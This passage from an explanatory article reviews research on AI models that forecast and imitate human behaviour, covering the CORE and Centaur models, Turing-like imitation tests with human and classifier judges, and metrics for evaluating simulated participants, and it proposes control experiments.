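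Two of Centaur's developers have since tried to build a model from explicit principles. *A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale* (Binz and Schulz, 2026) describes CORE, which has about 450,000 parameters compared with Centaur's 70 billion. CORE's memory stores the difference between each input and what the model had predicted, and old associations fade. On new participants, CORE's score works out at 0.44 per choice and Centaur's at 0.65, where lower is better. CORE had an advantage in this comparison because it had trained on all of these experiments, while Centaur had trained on only some. But CORE also beat an ordinary transformer of similar design in all 62 studies.

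When the researchers ran CORE in place of participants, it reproduced 50 of 67 published effects. It did worst on language and social judgement, which depend on knowledge from outside the laboratory. Binz and Schulz call Centaur a black box and acknowledge that although CORE's principles are interpretable, its computations are not yet.

### Passing for a person

An imitation has to convince a judge but, unlike a forecast, doesn't have to match a particular person's choice. In *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues tested imitation on six language and vision tasks. They collected answers from 636 people and 37 AI agents, then ran 72,191 Turing-like tests with 1,916 human judges and ten machine judges. In most of these tests, the judge saw a finished answer or conversation and decided whether a person or a machine had produced it, whereas in Alan Turing's 1950 proposal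 the judge can ask questions.

The researchers measure how easily judges detect machines with

D = ½ [p(H | H) + p(M | M)],

where p(H | H) is the share of human answers that judges attribute to people, and p(M | M) is the share of machine answers that they attribute to machines. Perfect detection gives 1, and guessing gives 0.5. The next table shows the results for human judges.

| Task | Human answers judged human | Machine answers judged machine | D |
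|---|---|---|---|
| Describing a picture | 67% | 46% | 0.57 |
| Giving an associated word | 58% | 47% | 0.53 |
| Conversation | 66% | 47% | 0.57 |
| Naming a picture's main colour | 55% | 61% | 0.58 |
| Naming objects in a picture | 53% | 63% | 0.58 |
| Moving the eyes over a picture | 63% | 50% | 0.57 |

Judges did only slightly better than guessing, but this can reflect poor judges as well as good imitators. The clearest example is eye movements, because people rarely look at recordings of them. In a check that placed the same eye movements over different pictures, judges were right only half the time. Fooling judges on this task is therefore weak evidence of human-likeness.

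Letting judges ask questions made a large difference. In live conversations with a person and GPT-3.5 Turbo, they identified the machine every time. They did not always identify Llama 3 70B with its safeguards disabled, although longer conversations helped. These agents are several generations old, so the scores are a poor guide to what models can do in late 2026.

### Why simple machine judges did better

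The machine judges were mostly simple classifiers. A language model turned each answer into a list of numbers, and the classifier learned a boundary between human and machine answers. For picture descriptions, the classifier correctly labelled 72% of the human answers and 83% of the machine answers without seeing the pictures.

The classifier's main advantage was training on many labelled answers. Suppose people use a certain phrase in 6% of descriptions and a model uses it in 2%. Nobody would notice the difference from a few examples, but a classifier can learn many such small differences and combine them. Zhang and colleagues found no single property, such as sentence length or punctuation, that reliably distinguished machines from people across tasks.

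When the researchers trained the classifiers on as few labelled examples as human judges had received in a feedback session, people did better than the classifiers on picture descriptions and about equally well on conversations. The classifiers remained better only on word associations. Their general advantage therefore came largely from training on more labelled examples.

How human the chatbot Blenderbot seemed depended heavily on the judge. In conversations between two machines, human judges took it for a person 67% of the time, while they took people talking to each other for people 64% of the time. But it was the easiest chatbot for the classifier to detect. The human judges read whole conversations and the classifier was given single sentences, so Blenderbot could evidently hold a convincing conversation even though its sentences differed measurably from people's.

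How well a model imitated people was also only weakly related to its ordinary performance. Researchers usually score picture descriptions by their overlap with descriptions people have written. The model GIT scored higher than BLIP on this measure, but BLIP imitated people better, with judges recognising only 37% of its descriptions as a machine's. The comparison covers one task and a small number of models, so it can't show how weak the link is in general.

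### Simulated participants

Researchers can also check whether a group of simulated people reproduces a known result, instead of using a judge. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation*, using 12 published studies and 45 hypotheses that later human research supports. They ran ten language models, each with four kinds of prompt, ranging from no description of the participant to a detailed life story.

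Their first measure, the Probability Alignment Score, is about an effect's existence and direction. For people and agents separately, the researchers calculate the probability that an effect is positive, negative or absent, given the data. The score is the probability that both are in the same state:

PAS = h₊a₊ + h₋a₋ + h₀a₀,

where h stands for people and a for agents. If the human data make a positive effect 95% likely and no effect 5% likely, and the agents' data make them 60% and 40% likely, the score is 0.95 × 0.60 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.59.

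The second measure, the Effect Consistency Score, compares the sizes of effects:

ECS = 1 − MSE / V.

MSE is the average squared difference between human and simulated effects, and V is the MSE expected if the two were uncorrelated. Suppose three human effects are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 standard deviations, and the simulated effects are twice as large. The directions all match and the correlation is perfect, but MSE is 0.31 and V is 0.55, so the ECS is only 0.44.

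Versions of GPT-5 Nano had the highest overall PAS, 0.589, and the highest ECS, 0.292. Where people showed an effect, half of the simulated results showed no effect or the opposite effect. When the direction matched, 54% of the simulated effects were less than half or more than twice the size of the human ones. Many of the models were small or inexpensive versions, so stronger models might do better.

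The framing effect was one of the effects the agents failed to reproduce. People tend to prefer a certain outcome when the options are described in terms of lives saved, and a gamble when the same options are described in terms of lives lost. The agents often chose the certain outcome in both cases. Telling a model to act as a human participant did not reliably help. Adding details such as age and occupation raised the PAS by 0.034 on average, and adding a life story made almost no further difference.

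Such details also did little to help models forecast individuals. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) used data from Psych-201, a much larger collection of experiments, and found that adding facts about a person changed the forecasts by at most 0.02 standard deviations. It also found that the training that turns a language model into an assistant makes it worse at predicting people. Centaur's extra training had the opposite effect, improving forecasts by 0.28 standard deviations even on tasks it had not trained on.

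### Controls that could separate imitation from shared biases

A control distribution could help with all three kinds of test. For forecasts, researchers could train one copy of a model on real transcripts and another on transcripts altered to reverse an effect, for example so that people remember longer lists better. Both sets would need to be equally predictable. A model that fits any regularity should learn both equally fast, while a learner with human biases should need more examples to learn the reversed set. Llama was already trained on a great deal of text about people, which might also slow its learning of the reversed set, so a network trained from scratch would give a clearer result.

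To test imitation, judges could watch a player's progress on tile boards generated by an unfamiliar rule, such as spirals, and on matched control boards. If people find spirals natural, they should improve faster on the spiral boards than on the controls. A program that only copies recorded habits, such as pausing or clicking near red tiles, would have no spiral games to copy. Judges might mistake it for a person on the control boards but recognise it as a program on the spiral boards because it fails to improve.

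To test whether a simulated participant is recalling a famous study's result, researchers could keep the study's wording but remove the cause of its effect. In the framing problem, both versions could state how many people live and how many die. The researchers would first confirm that people's choices no longer differ between the two versions. An agent that remembers the published result might still switch from the certain outcome to the gamble, whereas one that responds to the framing should not.
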